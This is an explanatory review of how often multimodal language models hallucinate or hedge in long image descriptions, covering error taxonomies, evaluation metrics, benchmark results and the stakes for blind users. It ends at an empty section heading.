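# Hallucination and hedging in long image descriptions by multimodal language models

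## What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as a hedge, in an image description?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. It can write a long description of a photograph, from several sentences to several hundred words, covering the objects, their colors and positions, any printed text, and the scene as a whole. The description may include details that are not in the picture, which researchers call hallucinations. Models also differ in how firmly they word their descriptions. One will state that a cat is asleep by the sink, while another will use a hedge, a softening phrase such as "there appears to be a cat."

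Blind and low-vision people have the most at stake, because they cannot check a description fully, or at all, by looking. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, point out that many photograph their surroundings and ask an app such as Be My AI what the picture shows. Publishers use model descriptions when they write alt text, which screen readers speak aloud in place of an image. Developers use them to build training data. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, mention training sets that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates rather than from the images.

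### How a model writes a description

Most current systems have three parts, which *LRCP* (2026) and *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) lay out in much the same way. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. A projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted vectors together with the user's request and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *LRCP* gives the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens, which in simplified notation is:

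p(answer | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

V stands for the image vectors, T for the request, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. Each new token depends on the image and on everything the model has already written. If the model writes "kettle" when the image has no kettle, that word becomes part of the input for every later token. Nothing in the formula compares a finished sentence with the image.

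*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that images change only the input stage. After that, the model works like a text-only one and has the same training objective of predicting the next token. It generates hedges the same way, so the word "possibly" does not by itself show that the model has measured its own doubt. Whether hedges match the real chance of error (calibration) has to be tested.

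### Claims and hallucinations

To check a description, researchers first split it into claims, the smallest pieces that can be true or false on their own, such as "the mug is blue". In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to do the splitting and compared its output with human splits of 300 samples. On the image tasks, GPT-4.1's claims covered 96% of the human ones.

A hallucination is a claim that the image contradicts or does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for SHEEP, its dataset of faulty answers about images. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), the term entered computer vision through work on sharpening low-resolution images, where making up realistic detail was useful.

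The usual kinds are these:

- object: the description names a thing that is not there;
- attribute: the thing is there, but its color, material or state is wrong;
- relation: two things are there, but the description puts one on the wrong side of the other;
- count: the number is wrong;
- misread text: a sign reads "STOP" and the description has "SHOP".

Schemes differ in some of their categories. Yang and colleagues add events, such as an action that nobody in the picture is performing, and *HalDec-Bench* (2026) has separate labels for location and direction. Calling a van a bus could count as inventing an object or as misdescribing one. Mickus and colleagues count it as a misdescription, and confusion between those two labels was one of the main sources of disagreement in their data.

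The unit of counting matters more than the labels. Under the formal definition in *OmniHallu*, one unsupported claim makes the whole output hallucinated. *HalDec-Bench* applies a similar rule to each sentence, whereas Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark only the fewest characters an editor would have to change. If a description makes forty claims and only one is wrong, such as an object's color, the whole description is hallucinated under the first rule but 97.5% correct when each claim is counted separately.

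Omission is a separate fault from hallucination. Mickus and colleagues asked whether the text was true of the image, not whether it mentioned everything in it. A description's coverage is the share of the image's relevant facts that it mentions. For example, describing a photo of a kitchen only as "This is a kitchen" gives almost no coverage, even though it contains no hallucination.

Opinions also need their own category. Long descriptions often end with a remark about mood, such as the "hustle and bustle" of a street scene in an example from Gunjal and colleagues. They label such passages "analysis" rather than accurate or inaccurate, unless the analysis is implausible, in which case they label it inaccurate. *FaithScore* (2023) had annotators skip analytical passages altogether. When Gunjal and colleagues instead merged analysis with accurate text to train a hallucination detector, the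 detector gave analysis very high scores, which favored descriptions with more commentary and less about the picture.

Inferences are harder to classify. Mickus and colleagues accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, but reject "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. Other claims fall between those cases. For example, the red contents of an unlabeled jar are probably tomato sauce. The image gives that claim some support, so it is not a hallucination in the sense above, but nobody can confirm it by looking, so "unverifiable" is a better label. A scheme without such a label has to count these claims as either hallucinations or correct, and that choice changes the measured error rate. The SHEEP guidelines generally treat new facts that cannot be verified from the image as hallucinations, while annotators for *HalDec-Bench* could answer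 "unknown".

Even with detailed rules, people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Three annotators judged each item in SHEEP, and on randomly drawn model answers, their agreement about whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues report 0.89 for images, on a different but comparable statistic. Some of the gap probably comes from the task. Yang and colleagues' annotators judged claims that GPT-4.1 had already separated out, while the SHEEP annotators had to find the faulty words themselves, in answers about deliberately awkward material such as three-legged cats.

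### Hedges and their look-alikes

A hedge is wording that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "possibly", "likely" or "appears to be". A claim stated as fact is a plain assertion. Much of what researchers know about spotting hedges comes from other kinds of text. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition on biology papers and Wikipedia articles. In the biology papers, each hedge was marked with its scope, the part of the sentence that the doubt covers. One example, "mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", states the thickening as fact and hedges only the diagnosis. Similarly, the image description "A glass jar, possibly of tomato sauce, stands by the stove" is plain about the jar and its position and hedges only the contents, so a method that labels whole sentences as hedged or plain will get part of it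 wrong.

A hedged claim can still be a hallucination. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators leave the phrase "it might be" unmarked and judge the claim it qualifies. If there is no bus in the picture, "possibly a bus" is both a hallucination and a hedge, so annotators need separate labels for whether a claim is true and whether it is hedged.

Some expressions that linguists class as hedges change the claim without changing the speaker's commitment to it. Ulinski and Hirschberg (2019), in *Crowdsourced Hedge Term Disambiguation*, contrast "I think the ball is blue" with "The ball is sort of blue". A speaker can be certain that a ball is sort of blue. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, follow older work in linguistics in calling expressions like "sort of" approximators and those like "I think" shields. Only shields bear on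 reliability. The two often occur together. For example, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, made a weather forecast vaguer by changing "is" to "might be around", where "might" lowers the commitment and "around" makes the number approximate.

Other words look like hedges but express no doubt in context. Ulinski and Hirschberg contrast "The problem appears to be a bug", where the verb is a hedge, with "A man suddenly appeared in the doorway", where it is not. Image descriptions often use the verb in the second sense, as when a logo "appears" on a mug. Their list of 117 potential hedges also includes "several" and "mostly", which a describer may use without any doubt. People distinguish these uses well when they see the sentence. Paid online workers chose between a hedging and a non-hedging definition for each of 20,683 occurrences, and in a sample that the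 two researchers labeled themselves, the workers' majority vote matched the researchers' labels in 96.65% of cases.

Counting words from a list does much worse. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, found that a keyword count scored the phrase "never absolutely totally confident" as high certainty. In interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the keyword method produced a correlation of 0.85 between negative and emphatic language, which fell to 0.21 when a language model classified each sentence in context. The comparison labels came from a model, so the size of the drop is less certain than the examples. In an image description, a keyword count could make the same mistake with "not clearly visible" by counting "clearly" as a sign of certainty.

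A general-purpose model with a short prompt may not detect hedges reliably. Paige and colleagues tested hedge detection on retellings of a cartoon. Without a set of worked examples, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of at most 0.54 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model that they had trained on hand-labeled hedges reached 0.91. Newer models may well do better, but a study of hedging in descriptions still has to check its detector against human labels.

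A remark on image quality, such as "The photo is blurry", is an assertion about the photograph rather than a hedge about what it shows. It gives the reader a reason for caution without saying which details to doubt. Huh and colleagues therefore tag image quality separately from image content in their collection of long answers to blind people's questions. One answer includes both a hedge about an object, which "might be a jar of pasta sauce", and a remark on the image, in which the text is "not completely legible".

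If the answer had said only that nobody could identify the product from this photo, it would have been an abstention, which states that the question can't be answered from the image instead of answering it. In the same collection, 56% of experienced human describers' answers to unanswerable questions included such a statement, often alongside a tentative guess.

### A worked example

Imagine a photograph of a kitchen. A blue mug stands to the right of the stove, beside a plate of toast crumbs and an unlabeled glass jar with something red in it. A white bowl holds three lemons. A towel hangs from the oven door, and a wall calendar is open at a page that reads "MAR". The area around the sink is out of focus, with a dark, crumpled cloth in it. One burner is lit, with nothing on it. A model describes the scene as follows:

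> A blue mug stands to the left of the stove, and a kettle sits on one of the burners. Beside the mug is a glass jar, possibly of tomato sauce. A red bowl holds four lemons, and what looks like a towel hangs from the oven door. A calendar appears on the wall, open at May. The photo is blurry near the sink, where there appears to be a cat asleep. Someone has just eaten breakfast here, and the room feels cozy.

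| Claim | Against the image | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is blue | supported | plain |
| The mug is left of the stove | hallucinated (relation) | plain |
| A kettle is on a burner | hallucinated (object) | plain |
| A glass jar is beside the mug | supported | plain |
| The jar holds tomato sauce | unverifiable | hedged |
| The bowl is red | hallucinated (attribute) | plain |
| The bowl holds lemons | supported | plain |
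| There are four lemons | hallucinated (count) | plain |
| A towel hangs from the oven door | supported | hedged |
| A calendar is on the wall | supported | plain ("appears" is no hedge here) |
| The calendar is open at May | hallucinated (misread text) | plain |
| A cat is asleep near the sink | hallucinated (object) | hedged |
| Someone has just eaten breakfast | unverifiable | plain |

The table leaves out the blur, which is a remark on image quality, and the coziness, which is an opinion. Six of the thirteen claims are hallucinations, or 46%. A stricter splitter would add "there is a mug" and similar claims for the stove, bowl, oven and sink. All five are true, so the rate would drop to 33% with no change in the text. Neither figure reflects the omission of the lit burner, which a person in that kitchen most needs to know about.

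A blind reader has only the wording to go on. The description states the details about the blue mug and the kettle equally plainly, but only the one about the mug is true. The reader can use that detail at once, but has no cue to doubt the one about the kettle and may reach across a lit burner to find it. Misreading the month on a calendar does little harm, but the same mistake on a medicine label could do a lot.

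The claim about the towel is true and hedged, so the reader may discount it, or walk over and feel the oven door to make sure. One check takes little effort, but if a description hedges everything, its hedges no longer help the reader decide what to check.

The hedged mention of a cat is false, but it is less harmful than an unhedged one because the reader has some warning and can check by hand or ask somebody. The reader may still remember the cat, though. Paige and colleagues cite an experiment with spoken stories in which listeners repeated hedged details less often than unhedged ones but were more likely to remember them.

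## How many details in long descriptions are wrong?

Measured error rates depend heavily on what researchers count and which pictures they use. Early studies counted only objects in one-sentence captions. Newer studies check colors, positions, quantities and printed text in 200-word descriptions. One of them found errors in a quarter to nine-tenths of the descriptions, depending on the kind of picture.

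### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

In one of their examples, a system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photo with no bench. The sentence mentions three objects and one is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1.

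A program searches each caption for 80 kinds of object that annotators had outlined in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and uses a list of synonyms to match words like "player" to "person". It counts an object as present if annotators outlined it in the photo or a human-written caption for the same photo mentions it. By this measure, the systems of 2018 hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

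Researchers still use CHAIR. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses it to score descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photos, generated with the prompt "Describe this image in detail" and limited to 140 tokens each, or roughly 100 words.

CHAIR's fixed list of 80 kinds of object is poorly suited to long descriptions, though. In the kitchen description from the previous section, CHAIR would catch the invented cat but miss the other five hallucinations. The kettle is not on the list, and the mug's position, the bowl's color, the number of lemons and the month on the calendar are not objects. Long descriptions contain many such details.

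Another weakness of CHAIRₛ is that the 2026 paper computes it per caption instead of per sentence, so a description with one hallucinated object scores the same as a description with many.

### Checking everything else

One alternative is to split the description into claims and check each against the image, as FaithScore did in 2023. This covers colors, counts and positions as well as objects, and it gives an error rate per claim. But the rate depends on how finely the description is split, as the kitchen description showed. If a model checks the claims, its mistakes also affect the rate.

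Another method is to mark the wrong words in the text. This needs no splitter and shows exactly where each error is, but the instructions affect how much gets marked. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark as little as possible. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by contrast, uses models as annotators and tells them to mark anything that the image does not clearly support. It also asks them to estimate how likely three human annotators would be to agree on each marked passage.

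A third approach tests what a reader could learn from the description. A language model reads only the description and answers questions about the image. The model can decline to answer if the description doesn't mention a point, so this method measures coverage as well as errors. It misses hallucinations that none of the questions cover. POPE, a common test, instead asks the model that sees the image yes-or-no questions about objects, so it doesn't examine what that model writes in a description.

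### Errors in 1,000 long captions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count of wrong details in long descriptions, in *DetailVerifyBench*. They had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images, 200 each of nature photos, charts, software screenshots, film frames and posters. The captions averaged just over 200 words. The prompts asked for visible facts, not mood or guesses about what happens next, which removes most of the analysis that complicates other counts.

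Paid annotators then compared each caption with its image and corrected what was wrong, keeping the original wording wherever they could. The differences between the original and corrected captions showed where each error was. The annotators cross-checked their work, and any batch that fell below 97% on a final check went back for revision.

| Images | Words per caption | Captions with an error | Errors per caption | Errors per 1,000 words |
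|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photos | 148 | 26% | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 0.96 | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 1.37 | 7.0 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 3.07 | 14.3 |
| Posters | 257 | 90% | 2.88 | 11.2 |
| All | 202 | 63% | 1.72 | 8.5 |

The last two columns are conversions of the published counts, which total 1,724 error locations. Posters have the highest share of faulty captions, but film frames have more errors per thousand words because the poster captions are longer. Compared with nature photos, film frames have about three times as many faulty captions and six times as many errors per word.

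Wang and colleagues did not count claims, so their data don't include an error rate per claim. A rough estimate is possible using the kitchen description, which makes 13 claims in 82 words. If Gemini-3-Pro's captions were equally dense, about 1.5% of its claims about nature photos and about 9% of its claims about film frames would be wrong. Most claims would be true in either case, but nearly every description of a film frame would contain something false.

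The kinds of error also vary with the image. Wrong spatial relations are the most common error overall, and they dominate in film frames and posters. Misread text is the most common error in screenshots and charts, while wrong colors and wrong categories are the most common in nature photos. CHAIR would detect few of these errors.

Several features of the study limit how far its error rates apply elsewhere. The researchers chose images that were prone to hallucination, so a random sample of photographs would probably produce fewer errors. One model wrote all the captions. The annotation company received 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for a clean one, which rewards careful checking but could also encourage annotators to correct acceptable details. But annotators will also sometimes miss a mistake when comparing 200 words with a crowded poster. The counts leave out omissions because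 annotators corrected only what the captions said.

Specialist images can be even harder. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, automatic keyword matching flagged hallucinations in 62% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model. The rate was about 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Keyword matching is much cruder than human correction, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. But a model judge that rated severity also found at least one hallucination with direct clinical impact in 36% to 80% of outputs, so there is little reason to assume that a low error rate on nature photos carries over to X-rays.

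### Models miss most of the real errors

If models could reliably find hallucinations, researchers could measure error rates cheaply and apps could warn users. Wang and colleagues tested how well models find them by giving 14 models each image with its caption. The models had to copy the caption word for word and put tags around whatever was wrong.

Models are scored on which tokens they mark as wrong. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong tokens that are marked, and F1 combines the two. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, had the best F1 on Gemini-3-Pro's real errors, at 0.13. Its precision was 0.15 and its recall was 0.16, so most of the tokens it marked were correct, and it missed most of the wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.07. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.10 when checking its own captions.

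These scores may slightly understate how well the models did. A precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.16 would give an F1 of about 0.15, but the reported F1 is 0.13, which suggests that the researchers scored each caption separately and then averaged. More than a third of the captions had no errors, and the paper does not explain how it scored them. If they all counted as zero, the best model's F1 on the faulty captions alone would be about 0.21, which is still poor.

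The same models did far better on planted errors. Gemini-3-Flash created these by altering facts in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 then tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. The researchers removed any change that GPT-5.2 caught and repeated the process, so that finding the remaining ones should require the image. Gemini-3.1-Pro still located them with an F1 of 0.66.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the errors arise. A planted error is an isolated change to clean text, whereas a real one is tied to how the model composed the description. Some real errors are also very plausible. In one screenshot, the caption listed a Safari icon in the row of apps at the bottom of a Mac's screen. The icon is normally there, and most of the models missed its absence. Misread text was the easiest kind of error to find, but the best recall among the closed models was still only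 0.40. Most models had recall below 0.15 for errors in spatial relations, the most common kind.

Models' good results on planted errors do not carry over to real ones, so studies that use a model to measure hallucination rates need to compare its judgments with human judgments of real errors. Checking one claim at a time is probably easier than searching a 200-word description for errors, so claim-by-claim checkers may do better than these results imply. Planted errors are still useful for comparing models, because the models' F1 rankings were similar in both tests (correlation of 0.86).

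### Accuracy and coverage

A model can make fewer errors by writing less. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, measured both sides of that trade-off for 13 models on 346 images. They divided each image into regions, including background such as sky and walls, and prepared 25,650 multiple-choice questions about the regions (roughly 74 per image). They then gave each model the prompt "Please describe this image in detail."

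A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, answered the questions from the caption alone. It could pick one of four answers or a fifth option, "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined", which the paper calls "Uncertain". Three figures follow:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

accuracy when answered = right answers ÷ questions answered

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answered

This coverage score only approximates the share of relevant facts that the caption mentions. The table shows results for five of the 13 models, with the percentages converted into answers per image.

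| Model | Tokens per caption | Coverage | Accuracy when answered | Right answers per image | Wrong answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36% | 94.5% | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 51% | 93.9% | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58% | 93.4% | 40.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 68% | 93.2% | 46.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 561 | 74% | 93.3% | 50.9 | 3.7 |

All 13 models have similar accuracy on the questions their captions answer, from 92.7% to 94.5%, with GPT-4o, the oldest, at the top. They differ mainly in coverage, the share of questions their captions answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro's captions supplied twice as many right answers as GPT-4o's and about two and a half times as many wrong ones. Choosing by accuracy alone would favor GPT-4o, even though its captions left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered.

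Gemini-3.1-Pro used more than three times as many tokens as GPT-4o but gave only twice as many right answers. The next section covers whether longer descriptions also become less accurate as they go on.

Neither model's choice is right for everyone. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they preferred captions that covered more or captions that were more often correct. The task also matters. Fifty facts with four mistakes may work well for a general impression of a holiday photo, but someone who wants to know whether a burner is lit needs that one fact to be right.

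The "Uncertain" figure, 64% for GPT-4o and 26% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, measures how often the reading model gave that answer, not how often the captions hedged. The reading model picks "Uncertain" mostly when a caption omits a fact or leaves it unclear. Given "a glass jar, possibly of tomato sauce" and a question about the contents, it might answer "tomato sauce" or "Uncertain", and the scores do not distinguish hedged details from omitted ones. GPT-4o's short captions are enough to explain much of its high figure.

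The results also depend heavily on which model reads the captions. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the captions of the three best models with two other readers. Overall accuracy for the same Gemini-3.1-Pro captions was 69% with Qwen3-32B, 43% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78% with Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute most of the difference to how readily each reader guesses, since a guess among four options is sometimes right and "Uncertain" always counts as wrong in overall accuracy. The three captioning models ranked in the same order with every reader, so their ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

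The method can also miss invented objects, because its questions concern regions that are really in the image. A caption could describe a kettle on an empty stove without losing a point, unless a question asked what was on the burners. Some wrong answers also come from the reading model misinterpreting a correct caption. An accuracy of 93% when answered is therefore not the share of claims in the caption that are true.

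Finally, two of the tested models helped create the test. Gemini-3.1-Pro described each region, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions from those descriptions. The questions may therefore favor the sort of detail that Gemini tends to mention. Three annotators reviewed 26,062 draft questions in about 200 hours, or under half a minute each, and deleted 1.6%. This review can remove wrong answers, but it does not make the choice of topics neutral, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest coverage of all 13 models even though it helped write the questions.

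### Photographs taken by blind people

A caption may contain the answers to most of 74 questions and still omit what its reader wanted to know. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific information they needed. Most tests also use better photographs than those blind people take, which are often blurred, badly framed or sideways.

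In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied both problems with 1,859 photos of household products from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind photographers. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B each described every photo, and four researchers judged the resulting 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, for example light red kidney beans by Great Value.

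The table shows the share of captions that were wrong or incomplete.

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Blur only | 143 | 21.7% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 16.4% | 23.6% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 10.9% | 12.7% | 29.1% | 65.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 42.7% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 81.3% |
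| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| Any fault or combination | 1,130 | 25.1% | 28.3% | 55.9% | 63.9% |

GPT-4.1 failed about once in 67 attempts on clear photos and once in four on photos with any fault. Blur lowered performance the most across the four models combined, followed by bad framing and rotation, although Molmo did worst on rotated images. Nearly 60% of the faulty photos had more than one fault.

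Garg and colleagues kept only photos that at least three out of five paid online workers had been able to caption, and dropped any in which the researchers themselves could not confirm the product. People could therefore still identify these products, so the failures are due to the models rather than unreadable photos. Because this selection removes the worst pictures, the failure rate across everything that blind people photograph could well be higher.

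Many of the wrong captions named a specific product with full confidence, so a blind cook could not have told from the wording that they were guesses. In a photo of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero, only the word "Zero" was in the frame. GPT-4.1 described Dr Pepper, and the other three models described Pepsi. For a blurred can of kidney beans, Gemini 2.5 Flash described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama described tomato soup, and Molmo described turkey chili.

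The prompt may have encouraged this, since it required "clear, direct, and objective language" and prohibited mentioning blur or pointing out that an object was only partly visible. A model that followed those instructions had little opportunity to warn the reader. The captions are therefore weak evidence of how the four models would express doubt without those instructions.

Because the scoring is strict, the table does not show hallucination rates. For a photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, GPT-4.1 gave the right brand and type of medicine, but its caption counted as wrong because it left out "maximum strength". Abstentions also counted as wrong. Shown a yogurt lid, GPT-4.1 said it could not identify the brand and scored no better than Gemini, which called the lid a Godiva chocolate.

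The scoring also missed some hallucinations. For a second photo of the Mucinex box, GPT-4.1 reported 14 tablets and Gemini reported 10. Both captions counted as correct because the scoring covered product, brand and variety but not the number of tablets.

Treating omissions as failures makes sense for the study's purpose. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images, asking how often they encountered faults in product descriptions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Respondents gave the highest average rating, 3.8, to accurate descriptions that lacked critical information. One had wanted to know the color of a lipstick, but the description gave every detail except the color. Inaccurate descriptions averaged 3.2 and completely made-up ones 2.7.

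The survey probably understates hallucinations relative to omissions. Users notice when a description leaves out the color they asked for, but they may never discover that a plausible brand name is wrong. One respondent noticed that the AI had identified canned pears as peaches, in a household where the husband was severely allergic to peaches, but similar mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

### The newest models

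Most of these figures are for models that have since been replaced, and models' vision has improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models can spot assembly mistakes in photos of IKEA furniture. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model scored 28% in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 80% by September 2026. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's top models had failed, though their geometric reasoning was still about as good as young children's.

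Neither test involves writing a description, and a model that can find a misplaced bracket when asked about it may still invent one in the middle of a long paragraph. A search in early December 2026 found no error counts for long descriptions by GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* tests GPT-6.2 on six visual challenges, too few to estimate an error rate.

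The CapProbe results suggest that the newest models may not make fewer mistakes per detail. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, both from June 2026, had 93.2% accuracy when answered, slightly below the 94.5% of GPT-4o from May 2024. Captions became much more informative over those two years, but the share of wrong answers stayed about the same.

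## Why do longer descriptions contain more hallucinations?

Longer descriptions contain more hallucinations partly because they make more claims, which would lead to more errors even if every claim were equally reliable. But most studies also find that claims become less reliable after the opening sentences. Researchers have several explanations for this decline, some better supported by experiments than others.

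### If every claim were equally risky

Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and an error in one claim does not affect the others. For a description with n claims:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% for 10 claims, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. At the density of the kitchen description in the first section, 50 claims take about 315 words. The expected number of errors is the number of claims times 2%, so 50 claims contain one error on average. The expected share of wrong claims stays at 2% at any length.

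Real errors are not independent. Gemini-3-Pro's chart captions in the previous section averaged 0.96 errors each. If those errors had occurred independently at a constant rate, about 62% of the captions would have contained at least one, but only 41% did. The errors came in clusters, perhaps because some charts were much harder to read than others.

Whether p is constant matters when choosing how long a description should be. If p is constant, both halves of a description have the same proportion of false details on average, so cutting the second half doesn't change the average accuracy. If p rises along the text, the second half has a higher proportion of false details, and cutting it makes the description more accurate on average.

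### Where the errors fall

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a position score for each object in a description:

position score = index of the object in the description ÷ length of the description

In the 82-word kitchen description, "kettle" is word 13, giving it a relative position of 0.16, while "cat" is word 70, at 0.85. Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects cluster toward the end of descriptions. Calculating the error rate there would also require counting the real objects mentioned in the same part of the text.

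*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) gives hallucination rates for 1,500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that much of this research relies on. In the first claim of a description, 4.1% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onward. The descriptions averaged only 3.3 claims each, so a "claim" in this paper covers more text than in the kitchen example.

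The point at which an object first appears in a description is a weaker predictor of hallucination in newer models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six models describe 5,000 MSCOCO photos and recorded where each object first appeared. For three older models, a randomly chosen hallucinated object came later than a randomly chosen real one 83% to 89% of the time. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the figure was 72% to 77%, compared with the 50% expected if position made no difference.

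Errors also don't always keep increasing toward the end of a description. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split human-written descriptions of 198 images into claims and used a verifier model to look for each claim in descriptions by six models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They then divided each model's description into quarters. They counted a sentence as supported if it matched at least one reference claim, contradicted if it only conflicted with reference claims, and generic if it did neither.

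The published averages imply that about 37% of the text was contradicted in the first quarter of the descriptions, 47% in the middle half and 39% in the last quarter. These percentages give more weight to sentences about fine detail. The share of generic text rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. For three of the six models, the last quarter had fewer contradictions than the first.

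A generic sentence may be filler, such as a remark that the atmosphere is calm, or a correct detail that the human writer left out. The reference may also be wrong, so these shares don't measure how often the models misdescribe the image. But the pattern fits what *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported for older models. In those models' descriptions of 300 MSCOCO photos, real and hallucinated objects both became rarer in roughly the last 10% of the text, where models tend to sum up the mood.

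*NoLan* (2026) finds no consistent trend in hallucination with position, but it uses an indirect measure of hallucination and covers only the first 13 tokens of LLaVA-1.5's answers. That is about one sentence, which is too short to show what happens over a long description.

### Long and short descriptions compared

Another way to test for a constant p is to compare whole descriptions of different lengths. In a 2024 study, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, gave 12 models 25 different instructions for describing 256 MSCOCO photos. Depending on the instruction, the average description ran from around ten words to more than 100. They then fitted a straight line for each model:

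hallucination rate = β × length + α

The LeHaCE framework reports the hallucination rate at a chosen description length and the slope β, the rise in that rate with each extra word. The main rate is CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the photo. All 12 slopes were positive, whereas a constant p would give a slope of zero. The correlation between length and hallucination rate ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. The table shows the fitted rates for five models.

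| Model | Rate at 20 words | Rate at 80 words | Rise per 10 words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4% | 10.6% | 1.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3% | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| LLaVA | 7.2% | 10.5% | 0.5 |
| Otter | 8.8% | 20.5% | 1.9 |

InstructBLIP had the lowest error rate of the 12 models at 20 words but only the sixth lowest at 80, so comparing models at a single length can mislead. On NoCaps, a second collection that differs more from the models' training photos, every model had higher error rates at all four tested lengths, and for nine of the 12 the error rate rose more steeply with length.

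Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only by changing the length of the description. Their data cannot fully establish this, because an instruction that asks for detail changes what a model describes as well as how much it writes. The slopes also come from 2023 and 2024 models. In the previous section's comparison of newer models, Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote three times as much as GPT-4o and was only about one percentage point less accurate on the questions its captions answered. Because that comparison is between different models, it does not show how accuracy changes when the same model writes more.

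### How much of the rise is a measuring error?

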